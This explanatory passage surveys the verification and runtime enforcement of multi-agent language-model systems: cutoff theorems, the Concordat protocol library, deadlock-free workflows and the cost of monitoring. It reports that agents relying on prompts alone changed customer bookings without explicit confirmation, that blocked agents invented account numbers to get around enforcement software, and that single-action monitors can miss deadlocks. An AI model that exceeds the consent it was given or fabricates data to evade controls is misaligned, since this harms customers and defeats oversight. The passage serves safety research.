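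In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to systems that move in discrete steps and have unknown dynamics. An agent is safe while its value B is at most 0. With their usual setting, the condition is that if all agents are safe, each agent's next B is at most 0.7 times its current one. All agents then remain safe at the next step and every later one, however many agents there are. The main experiments used three, five and seven agents, and nearly all stayed safe. As before, the guarantee depends on the network meeting the condition in every state, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to achieve by learning.

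### How well a template fits a language-model agent

The cutoff theorems have a similar gap, because they apply to a deployed agent only if its template describes it accurately. Four common assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents.

Most of the theorems assume an agent template with finitely many states. A language model without outside storage meets this condition because it can read only a limited amount of text at once, but an agent that can write files may not. Even without storage, a model that can read 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has around 10^500,000 possible inputs, so a deadlock cutoff of 2s − 1 agents, where s is the number of states, is useless. The cutoffs for trains and token rings don't depend on s, but someone still has to model-check the small instance, which requires a much simpler description of the agent.

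The agents must also be identical or belong to a fixed number of kinds. Copies of one model with the same prompt can meet this requirement even if they choose differently, because a template may allow several moves. Instructions that depend on an agent's number can violate the requirement. A rule that even-numbered agents take the right fork first creates only two kinds, which is allowed, but a different instruction for each number creates a new kind with every agent added.

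The method also requires a fixed set of ways for agents to interact. Language-model agents often exchange free text, and their actions may not match it. In the dining-philosophers runs with three rounds of messages, Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that Gemini agents followed their announcements 76.2% of the time. A template in which each announcement determines the next move would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Allowing any move after any announcement would make the template accurate, but fewer properties would hold for it.

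Finally, most of the theorems assume that an agent's rule doesn't depend on the size of the group. Rules in voting protocols do, but through explicit thresholds that a solver can handle. No such formula describes a language model whose prompt states the number of agents or lists all their opinions. If the software always offers the same actions, a safety proof that covers every possible choice still holds. But a prompt that grows with the group eventually exceeds what the model can read. If each agent adds 200 tokens, the prompt reaches a 100,000-token limit at 500 agents, and tests with 50 agents wouldn't show what happens then.

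### Making the agent follow a finite protocol

Software can enforce a template instead of relying on the model to follow it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library that does this for a single agent. The designer specifies a finite set of states, the actions allowed in each, and where each action can lead. The library checks that every state is reachable and can lead to a final state. At each turn, it offers the model only the allowed tools and rejects any other call before it takes effect.

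Whatever the model writes, its actions then form a run of the protocol. If a theorem shows that any number of copies of the protocol are safe together, language-model agents held to the protocol are safe too, as long as they can affect one another only through the enforced actions. Concordat doesn't supply such a theorem, and Sikaroudi leaves protocols with several parties to future work. Concordat's check that an agent can always finish doesn't rule out deadlocks between agents, as in the two-key example, where each agent could finish if it were alone.

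Sikaroudi tested the library on customer-service tasks for an airline, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers at first refused to say yes and told the agent to just do it. The table compares agents that had the rule only in their prompt with agents held to the protocol:

| Model | Runs with an unconfirmed change: prompt only | Protocol | Tasks passed: prompt only | Protocol |
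|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 112 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20 | 22 |

The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the same keyword test both unlocks the tools and defines a violation. The test would accept "yes, but not that one", so the protocol guarantees that the customer used the keyword, but not that they agreed to the change.

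The protocol also does not make the agent finish its task. In 13 of the Haiku runs, the prompt-only agent was the only one to pass. In 11 of these, the restricted agent had handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) derives a program for each of several agents from a single description of their whole workflow. For each decision, such as whether to repeat a step, one agent chooses a branch and its program makes it tell the others which one to follow. No agent therefore waits for a message from a branch that wasn't taken. A machine-checked proof shows that the programs cannot deadlock.

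Each workflow names a fixed set of agents, but the theorem covers every workflow in the language. A workflow generated for ten agents and another generated for a thousand are therefore both free from deadlock, without the need for a cutoff. Other properties still need their own proof. The theorem assumes that each call to a model returns a result of the right type. If a call never returns, any agent that needs its result will wait forever, and if the result is wrong, the workflow will continue with it.

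### What checking costs as agents are added

AgentProof, a tool that checks workflows before they run, can verify graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, according to an August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues. The workflow must be finite and known beforehand, but language models often make up their plans as they go. The evidence comes from one study of 18 workflows, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest grade.

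That speed doesn't carry over directly to systems with many agents, because the number of combined states can still grow exponentially as agents are added. A cutoff avoids this growth, but enforcing the protocol still takes work for every agent.

The one monitoring system in the survey with a measured time per rule takes milliseconds per check. Doubling the number of agents about doubles the number of checks, which can be split among separate computers if each rule concerns only one agent. A rule such as "no two agents write at once" requires a monitor that observes the whole group. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also checks individual messages during a run instead of proving properties of all possible runs, because full model checking would be impractical in a live system.

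Agents whose bad actions are blocked may also get little useful work done. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which software stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up account numbers and other identifiers to get around the software. The study used two open models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

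Dantas and colleagues compare seven verification and enforcement systems, of which only AgentProof addresses multi-agent safety, and only partly. A monitor that checks one action at a time can easily miss a deadlock, because each action leading to it may be allowed.
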